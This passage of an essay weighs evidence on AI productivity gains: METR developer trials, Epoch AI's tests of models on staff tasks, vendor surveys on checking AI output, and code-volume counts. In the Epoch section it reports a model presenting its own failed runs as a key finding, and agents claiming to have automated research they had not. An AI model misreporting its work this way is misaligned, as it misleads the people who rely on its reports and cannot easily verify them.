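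These results are compatible with METR's because a small new program with ready-made tests is close to the best case for a model, while a large old project maintained by the people who know it best is close to the worst. Becker, Rush and colleagues warn against applying the METR result to other settings.

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some had said that working with AI took less effort, which would be a good reason to keep using it even if it were slower. Measuring time would not capture that benefit, but the lower effort may help explain why developers felt faster than they were.

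### A follow-up with missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, and at first they seem to reverse those of the original trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
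| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* that people nevertheless shared the result as proof of an 18% boost.

Another reason METR considers the data unreliable is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment even harder. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

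Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

Agents also made time harder to measure, though METR judged this problem less severe. Some developers did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

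*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of about 20% after trying to account for the missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions deliberately favour AI, and its author does not present the figure as a best guess. Still, the result suggests that the selection problem does not necessarily mask a very large gain, at least with the tools of late 2025. Those tools are now old, and by METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete has since grown several times over.

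### Whole tasks with current models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested current models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two in the title, which score highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of such a test, in which slightly older models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

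In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders compared the models' work with a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had handed it in. The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones, so they may have done less than 65% of the job.

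In the most worrying failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

That conclusion was false, but the failed runs were real, so a reviewer who compared the report with the data would have found that the numbers matched. Catching the mistake required asking why so many runs had produced nothing, which takes experience running experiments.

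Other failures involved no false statements. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still designed a chart too crowded to read easily. The models also suggested promising research directions but did not turn them into runnable experiments. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

These examples were selected, so they can't show that the models invented nothing. But they fit the writer Ethan Mollick's view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". If so, a fact-checker would find fewer and fewer errors in work that is still not good enough to use.

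Reports from agents still need checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Owen and Bye asked models to discover a training method as good as one from a recent research paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

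Epoch's test measures whether a model can replace an employee on a task, which is a higher bar than saving the employee time. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements may be a good start or may take longer to fix than to redo, and the score doesn't show which. Epoch also drops some tasks that models now do well, which keeps the test hard but makes models look less useful to Epoch than they are. For example, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

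### Surveys of checking and rework

Most claims that checking AI output uses up the time it saves come from surveys. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects several of them, and Tech.co's *What Is the AI Rework Tax?* (2026) adds a survey of 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium-sized businesses. All the surveys in the table come from companies with something to sell, though one was produced with a university laboratory.

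| Survey | The company's business | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Accounting software | 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification |
| Foxit | Document software | Ordinary users save 3 hours 36 minutes a week and spend 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing output |
| Workday | Software for managing staff and finances | Correcting and rewriting poor output takes up 37% of the time saved |
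| Tech.co | Advice on business software, with commission on some links | For each hour of AI use, people spend about 16 minutes on checking and correction |
| BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab | Workplace coaching | 40% of employees received "workslop" in the previous month |

Sage calls its finding a "verification tax", but some of the verification time it counted is probably ordinary work. In the same survey, 19% of respondents said they spent more than 30 hours a week on verification, which is most of a full-time job. Finance departments checked figures long before they had AI, and the total hours don't show how many AI added. Sage also asked about the time spent working out how a model reached its conclusion in order to explain it to others. For 22% of respondents, this used up more than half of the productivity gain they had expected.

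Foxit's comparison, in which ordinary users appear to lose 14 minutes a week, is right only if those users ignored checking time when they estimated their savings. A user who reports saving about three and a half hours may already have subtracted the time spent reviewing AI output, in which case Foxit's calculation subtracts it twice.

Tech.co's article misdescribes its own survey when it reports that people spend 26% of the time AI saves on reviewing and correcting its work. The survey asked about checking per hour of AI use, and 26% is 16 minutes as a share of that hour. The share of saved time that goes to checking also depends on how long the job would have taken by hand. If someone uses AI for an hour and then checks the result for 16 minutes, checking uses up 13% of the two hours saved on a three-hour job, but 80% of the 20 minutes saved on an 80-minute job.

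Tech.co also found that businesses that spent less than five minutes per hour on checking saved the least time. Careful review may save more time than it takes by catching errors early, or these firms may use AI only for small jobs that need little checking and save little time.

Workday asked the question closest to what an employer wants to know. If its figure is right, rework takes up nearly four of every ten hours saved, which is substantial but still leaves a clear gain of about six hours. Wilkins (2026) goes much further in the headline of *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, claiming that errors are erasing any productivity gain. But the article relies mainly on Karen Feigh's explanation of why checking is tiring, which does not measure whether people save time overall.

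"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the recipient with the task. BetterUp and the Stanford laboratory surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States in September 2025. About 40% of the workslop passed between colleagues of equal rank, and 18% went from staff to their managers. A survey of senders leaves out the time that recipients lose to workslop, so it overstates what the employer gains.

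The survey is weak evidence about hallucination in particular, because a slide deck can be accurate and still be useless. Recipients may also have to guess whether a model produced a bad document, and a figure for one month in 2025 does not show how much poor work people received before they had AI.

### When people judge their own productivity

These surveys can overstate how long checking takes, but people also overstate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked how much faster they did their tasks with AI and how much more valuable their work was. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, while the median for value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

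One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken six by hand. The researcher can honestly report working six times as fast. But if the dashboard is only worth half an hour of the researcher's time, building it wasted half an hour, even if it worked perfectly and needed no checking.

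The estimates of value may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to be more realistic, or overcorrected.

The sample also poorly represents technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email replied, and many of the other participants came from its staff's networks. Still, METR does not dismiss the answers. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which at least suggests that participants believe in the benefits they report.

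People assessing AI at work can therefore make opposite mistakes. They may credit it with time saved on jobs that did not need doing, or blame it for review they would have done anyway. Averaging the two kinds of survey would not correct either mistake.

### Counting code

Companies often measure output instead. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nothing suggests that the count is wrong, though Anthropic sells Claude and was describing its business to investors.

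The figures show that AI has changed how Anthropic's engineers work, but not that each engineer is 45 times as productive. The value of code depends on what it does, and a model can write 500 lines where 50 would do. When developers in METR's 2025 trial had AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they still took longer to finish.

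Other measures of volume have the same weakness. Becker, Rush and colleagues cite studies of real workplaces and projects in which AI raised output by 14% to 51%. The researchers in those studies counted things like lines of code and pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review). A developer who splits one large pull request into three triples the count without doing more work.

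A rise of this size also changes how engineers can check code. If an engineer used to spend 20 minutes a day rereading new code, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 15 hours. Most of the extra code must therefore get a quicker look, an automatic test or a review by another model. That may be safe for code with good tests, but the volume of code doesn't show how well anyone checked it.

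Results for whole organisations are less impressive than the counts. Workday concluded that productivity gains were not leading to better outcomes at most organisations. METR notes that surveys have tended to give larger estimates than experiments, although most of the experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier. Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effect lags behind test scores because work that meets two thirds of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. On that view, the effect could grow quickly once models meet the required standard on more tasks.

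### Which gains survive

The best-supported claim is that AI saves time on short writing tasks that need few facts. The saving was large with a 2023 model, and there is little reason to think better models have made it smaller. Savings on small, well-specified programs with automatic tests are also credible, because the tests replace much of the human checking.

Experienced developers working on large projects they know well lost time when they used the AI tools of early 2025. They probably save time now, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. For open-ended tasks that need judgement, such as designing an experiment, the evidence supports using a model's work as a draft for someone who could do the task unaided, but not handing over the whole task. Claims of threefold or 45-fold gains don't hold if they are read as gains in value.

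Checking explains only part of the gap between the large claims and the smaller gains. In METR's 2025 trial, reviewing and cleaning up accounted for about 11 of the 19 extra minutes in the 100-minute example. In Workday's survey, rework took up a little over a third of the time saved. The two figures measure different things and neither is precise, but both leave much of the gap unexplained.

One of those causes is that AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, it takes 4 hours and the week's work takes 32, so the developer is 1.25 times as fast overall. If checking adds two hours, the figure falls to 1.18. The developer may still say that AI makes coding three times as fast, and most of the difference between 3 and 1.18 comes from the 28 hours of other work.

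Checking accounts for a larger share when every claim needs separate verification, as in a court filing. It accounts for a smaller share when people don't check, but then wrong answers go uncaught. On the consultants' brand case, an employer who looked only at the timesheets would have seen a time saving of up to 30% but not the wrong answers.
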